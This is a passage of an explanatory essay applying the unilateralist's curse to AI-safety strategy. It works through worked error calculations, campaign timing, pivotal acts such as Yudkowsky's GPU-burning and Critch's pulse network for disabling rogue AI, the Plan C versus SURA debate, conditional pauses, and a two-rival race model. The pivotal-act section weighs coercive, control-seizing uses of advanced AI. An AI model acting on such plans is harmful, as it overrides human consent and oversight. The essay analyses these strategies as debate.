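Suppose ten advocates each estimate the best year to begin, and their estimates are right on average, with independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of four years. By this reference's calculation, the earliest of the ten estimates will be about six years too early on average. With two advocates it would be a little over two years too early, and with twenty about seven and a half. Saad expects the field to become harder to coordinate as it grows, so the problem could get worse even if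 nobody's judgement did.

If each of the ten advocates adds six years to their own estimate, the campaign will start at about the right time on average, with a standard deviation of 2.3 years. That is more accurate than letting one advocate decide, but less accurate than waiting for the median date, which has a standard deviation of about 1.5 years. If only nine add the six years, the campaign will start about two years early on average.

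This is why acting first is evidence of acting too early. The evidence is fairly strong here, because advocates in a small field are likely to have considered the same campaigns. But six years is too large a correction if they all rely on the same forecasts. If they share half of the variance in their errors, the earliest estimate is only about 4.4 years before the group's average, and advocates who add six years will tend to wait too long. They can't correct the shared part of the error by comparing dates.

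Campaigning about the dangers of AI in general is no longer early, and no campaigner can now decide alone whether the issue enters politics. Mowshowitz's *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, from October 2026, cites a national poll in which nearly eight in ten Americans favoured slowing or stopping AI development. But AI ranked only 22nd of 39 issues by importance to voters, so campaigners could still affect how parties divide over it.

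Some people in the field also doubt that involving the public does much harm. Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks her colleagues exaggerate the danger. If she is right, a premature campaign about AI risk would do little harm, and the curse gives only a weak reason to hold back. For AI rights, where few people have firm opinions yet, the argument supports asking other advocates and waiting somewhat longer than seems best, but not a permanent ban, which would block even a campaign the cause needed.

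### Pivotal acts

A pivotal act is a single large action that would move humanity from a dangerous path to a safer one. In the usual example, one project builds advanced AI and uses it to stop all the others. Yudkowsky's illustration is burning all the world's GPUs, the chips that companies use to train AI. He argues that an AI too weak to be dangerous would also be too weak to perform such an act.

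In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), the AI safety researcher Andrew Critch objects even to planning such an act. He argues that a laboratory known to intend one would frighten its rivals, who would hurry to carry out their own version first and take more risks to do so. The laboratory would also have to hire people willing to violate property rights and national borders, and its chief executive might reasonably wonder whether these employees would one day turn on the company.

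Critch still wants the world to change course, but through many institutions acting in stages. His example is a network of devices that would use electromagnetic pulses to disable computers running rogue AI. Several states and companies could design, build and install different parts of it, so no single project would have to seize control and the world wouldn't change all at once.

Yudkowsky replied in the comments that this proposal was just as alarming once somebody filled in the details, such as who would monitor every computer in the world and what would happen to a country that refused. He had talked about burning GPUs "to be frank about these things being scary". Another commenter thought the pulse devices would amount to missiles, and asked what the system would do if it detected a rogue AI in China or Russia. These replies cast doubt on whether sharing out the work would avoid much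 of the coercion, though they don't show that one project should act alone.

Critch objects to pivotal acts for reasons other than the curse. If every project could judge perfectly whether a pivotal act would help, the curse would disappear, but rivals would still fear being shut down, and that fear would still speed up the race. The harm Critch describes also begins when others learn of the plan, even if nobody carries it out.

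The curse itself applies only weakly. Nobody can perform such an act today, and perhaps only one project ever will be able to. That project would then learn nothing from others' failure to act, because they couldn't have done it. The first project able to act might still be a poor judge, since one way to get there first is to spend less time on safety, but this selects for speed rather than for optimism about the act.

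The people affected would not all share the project's goals either. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute once planned to build AI and perform a pivotal act, which Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, calls an attempted coup. In *Holly Elmore Picks a FIGHT With Eliezer Yudkowsky!?*, Shapira replies that Yudkowsky would probably have involved more people as the work advanced. Elmore objects to the lack of consent, so her objection would apply even if the plan had worked.

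These objections make a good case for ruling out pivotal acts by private companies, provided that a shared process could achieve the same result. But outsiders can't easily check a company's intentions, so a ban on intending such acts would lack one of the main advantages of a ban. If companies kept such plans but stopped announcing them, rivals might be less afraid, but governments would find the plans harder to discover.

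### Building advanced AI first, or stopping alone

In October 2026 the essayist Scott Alexander started a dispute about whether the AI companies that take the danger most seriously should keep building. *Against SURA* (Alexander 2026) distinguishes two broad plans. Plan A is a global pause, preferably lasting decades. If that fails, Plan C is for the companies most committed to alignment (making AI systems behave as intended) to stay ahead of the others, then pause together on the brink of superintelligence and use their lead for safety research. They would release their system just before a less careful rival could overtake them.

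Alexander uses SURA ("Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness") for the view that careful companies must stop, their employees must quit and countries must restrict AI, whether or not everyone else carries on. Of the positions in the current debate, it is the closest to blanket abstention. Alexander prefers Plan A, but thinks SURA would ruin the backup plan by taking the most careful companies out of the race.

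The case for stopping doesn't depend on the curse. Mowshowitz, in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, thinks that building something that might kill everyone looks wrong in itself, though he allows that a cost-benefit analysis could sometimes override this. He also says that few people hold the full view Alexander attacks. In an exchange he reproduces, Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, is appalled that Alexander would trust one group to solve alignment "in a unilateral fashion" with a lead of six to twelve months. Habryka objects to a few people taking a huge gamble, and doesn't appeal to the effect of having many judges.

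The curse is still relevant to the dispute, because a company can race, or stop at least briefly, without anyone's permission. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026) describes how OpenAI paused its biggest training run for a few weeks to tighten security and run more safety tests. But one company can't bring about a general pause by stopping, because any other company can block it by carrying on. Since a single company that races can endanger everyone, the decision to race falls to whichever company is most optimistic.

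Geoffrey Irving, another AI safety researcher, thinks Alexander chose too easy a target. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, defends a pause in which a company stops work on more capable models, moves the staff to safety and products, and resumes training if others don't follow. Similarly, Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, recommends that the United States pause first to show China it is serious, try hard to negotiate, and resume as slowly as it safely can if the talks fail.

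A calculation shows why it matters whether the pause is conditional. Alexander thinks a really good version of Plan C would have at least a 90% chance of working, so suppose that a careful company has a 10% chance of causing disaster if it builds advanced AI first. Suppose also, for illustration, that the chance of disaster is 40% if a careless rival wins and 2% if everyone pauses. If the careful company pauses, then resumes because nobody follows, it loses a sixth of its safety advantage over the rival. The table also shows the results if the careful company has overestimated its own safety and its real risk is 30%.

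| Careful company's own risk | Stops for good | Pauses, and resumes if nobody follows |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 79% | 38% |
| 30% | 26% | 6% |

*Each choice lowers the danger if its chance of leading to a general pause is above the figure shown.*

The conditional pause requires much less confidence in the rivals. But the result also depends heavily on how much safer the careful company is, and its own staff are badly placed to judge that. Irving adds that a company that promises a conditional pause has to decide from ambiguous evidence whether others have followed, and companies seldom act on such evidence.

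People also disagree about how easy it would be to undo a pause. Grace thinks people are unlikely to go an extremely long time without restarting something so valuable. wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump we'll ever have*, expects a pause to scare off investors and thinks progress would then depend on the slow improvement of computer chips. OpenAI's few weeks provide little evidence about either prediction. ChinaTalk concludes that American companies could probably slow down without losing their lead over China, partly because Chinese developers would have fewer new American models to learn from. This conclusion supports slowing down more clearly than stopping altogether.

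A company that builds and releases a dangerous system may have no chance to correct the mistake. It also can't infer much from its rivals' decision to keep racing, since they hope to make money by doing so. The companies probably share the same errors, too. Several plan to have AI do much of the remaining safety research, and Lifland doubts that, even with that help, they are only a year or two from knowing how to align superintelligence. If the plan is unsound, a vote among the companies that rely on it would not reveal the problem.

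Competition can also make the least careful company's judgement decisive. 80,000 Hours points out that OpenAI's 2025 safety framework lets the company relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable protections. If every company had such a clause, one of them could lower the standard for all by releasing such a system.

#### Lesser evils and second militias

Vitalik Buterin thinks Plan C comes down to the belief that "we are the good guys". In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), he appeals to a principle he learned from Alexander's own earlier essays, that people should treat others in ways that would make the world better if everyone did the same. A plan to get ahead because your side is wiser fails that test, since the other side can adopt it too.

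Alexander replied that when people try to strike a bargain and fail, the better side has no duty to surrender. In Alexander's examples, Ukraine shouldn't lay down its arms even though war is evil, and a country shouldn't give up its nuclear weapons while its enemies keep theirs. Pace (2026), in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, instead imagines that Mexico's government learns that drug cartels are arming to overthrow it, and that a militia plans to overthrow it first, arrest the cartels and then restore democracy. Pace asks whether the government, having stopped the cartels, should reward the militia or arrest it too.

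Alexander and Pace disagree partly about whether anybody can stop the whole contest. In Alexander's example, nobody can call off the war, so refusing to fight helps the worse side. In Pace's, a government can stop both groups, and supporting the better one makes the government's job harder. Which example fits AI depends on whether a group decision is available.

So far that has been difficult. Antitrust law discourages the companies from agreeing among themselves, and Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* reports that the American and Chinese governments have refused to slow AI through regulation. The article also describes a proposal from more than two dozen researchers for a pause of about ten years. Manufacturers would stop making chips that can train advanced models and instead make chips that can only run existing ones. Very few firms control much of the chip supply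 chain, so governments would have fewer companies to police than if they had to watch every developer.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic still considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He defends working at the frontier as a "race to the top", in which a company's good practices pressure its rivals to copy them. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic is also racing to superintelligence, and that it could set a good example from second place.

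#### Employees who quit

An employee who resigns in protest also acts alone, but the curse gives little reason to rule this out. Robert O'Callahan left Google in October 2026 because his team was designing chips that would make AI faster and cheaper, and he thought AI was already advancing too quickly. Saad notes that freedom to act alone can be good when the person acting bears the burdens and everyone shares the benefits, and resigning comes close to that.

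Resigning still has downsides for everyone else, however. If 30 of a company's 100 researchers are seriously worried and 20 of them leave, the worried share of its researchers falls from 30% to 12.5%, and an internal vote becomes less likely to stop a dangerous project. Alexander wants careful companies to keep strong alignment teams for similar reasons. Mowshowitz thinks resigning and raising the alarm obviously works. He cites Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who once struggled to get lawmakers' attention. After a widely read resignation that autumn, about six members of Congress came to a meeting Soares had planned with one.

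### A race model that borrows the name

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* presents one of its results as a formal version of the unilateralist's curse, but most of the paper concerns a different problem. Two rivals are racing to deploy artificial general intelligence. Let V be the value of the prize, I the cost of deploying, π the probability that the system is safe, and D the loss that each rival suffers in a disaster. In the simplest case, where the loser gets no share of the prize, the expected payoffs are:

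First to deploy: πV − (1 − π)D − I

Second: −(1 − π)D

Both rivals suffer the disaster whoever causes it, so the disaster term cancels when they compare going first with going second. Each prefers to go first whenever πV is greater than I, however large D is. But going first has a positive expected payoff only if πV is greater than I + (1 − π)D. When πV falls between these two thresholds, in what the paper calls the "suicide region", each rival deploys even though its expected payoff is negative.

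Suppose I = 1, π = 0.8 and D = 20. The rivals will race for any prize worth more than 1.25, although it would have to be worth more than 6.25 to justify the risk. If D rises to 100, the prize would have to be worth more than 26.25 to justify the risk, but the rivals will still race for any prize worth more than 1.25.

Both rivals in this basic model know the odds, and each wants the prize for itself. They would learn nothing new by pooling their estimates, and they have no reason to discount their own judgement. The paper instead recommends making developers liable for the harm they cause, or sharing the prize so that they have less to gain from coming first.

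The paper invokes the unilateralist's curse for the case where each rival believes its own system would be safer. Going first then has an extra benefit, which the paper calls the "saviour premium", equal to D multiplied by the difference in safety. If each thinks its own system is 80% likely to be safe and the other's only 70%, and D is 20, the premium is 2. That is more than the cost of deploying, so each would race even if the prize were worth nothing. Because the premium grows with D, developers who fear disaster more race faster.

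This resembles the curse in that well-meaning people act on their own estimates and make everyone less safe. But if each rival thinks it is ten percentage points safer than the other, at least one of them is wrong by ten points or more. An error in one's own favour is a bias, and the curse Bostrom and colleagues describe arises even without bias. An outside body that compared the two developers' safety would do more to correct this bias than asking each developer to raise its threshold for acting.

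The cancellation also assumes that if one rival holds back, the other will certainly deploy. If there is a 10% chance that the other would hold back too, the smallest prize worth racing for rises from 1.25 to 1.75 when D = 20, and to 3.75 when D = 100. Even a small chance that the other rival would follow makes the size of the disaster matter again. A conditional pause like Irving's is one way to find out whether that chance exists.

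### A purchase only one funder could make

In 2017 Open Philanthropy promised OpenAI $30 million over three years, and Holden Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board. The grant was a risky safety strategy because it gave money and credibility to a company that might build advanced AI, in return for some influence over that company.

Probably few other funders with the same aims could have made such a deal. If none could, the fact that no one else made it wasn't evidence about whether it was wise. The grant may still have been a mistake, but the curse wouldn't explain why.

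Such a funder should still be careful. In the earlier model where the average step has a value of −1, someone who is the only person able to act should require an estimate above 1 before acting, because most steps of that kind are bad. If five people can each act, each should require about 1.6, and only the difference of about 0.6 comes from the curse.

A selection effect can also return if a company offers a board seat to several funders, because the one that accepts will tend to be the one that overrates the seat, as in an auction. The same can happen inside a foundation if any one of ten officers can commit the money.

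Even a single decision-maker faces a related problem when choosing the most promising of many options. Suppose a funder compares ten possible purchases whose true values vary around zero as in the earlier worked case, with errors of the same size. The best-looking one will have an average estimate of about 2.2 but an average true value of only about 1.1. If it costs the equivalent of 1.5, the funder will expect a gain but lose on average. It can correct this by moving all its estimates towards what such purchases usually achieve, without knowing what anyone else would have done.

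The answers for each strategy are:

| Strategy | Can many act alone? | Shared goals? | Independent errors? | Reversible? | Is others' inaction informative? | Group decision available? | Does the curse apply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing safety research | Yes | Mostly | Partly | No | For obvious ideas | Usually | Yes; get an outside review |
| Campaigning early | Yes | Mostly | Partly | Hardly | Yes | Yes | Yes; consult and wait longer |
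| Pivotal act | At most a few | No | Unclear | No | No | Only through governments | Barely; fear, coercion and consent matter more |
| Racing to build advanced AI | Several companies | Partly | Largely shared | Perhaps not | Little | With difficulty | Partly; competition is the larger problem |
| One company stopping | Yes | Partly | Largely shared | If brief | Little | With difficulty | Weakly; a conditional pause risks less |
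| Purchase open to one funder | No | Not relevant | Not relevant | Partly | No | Yes, as advice | No, unless selection returns another way |
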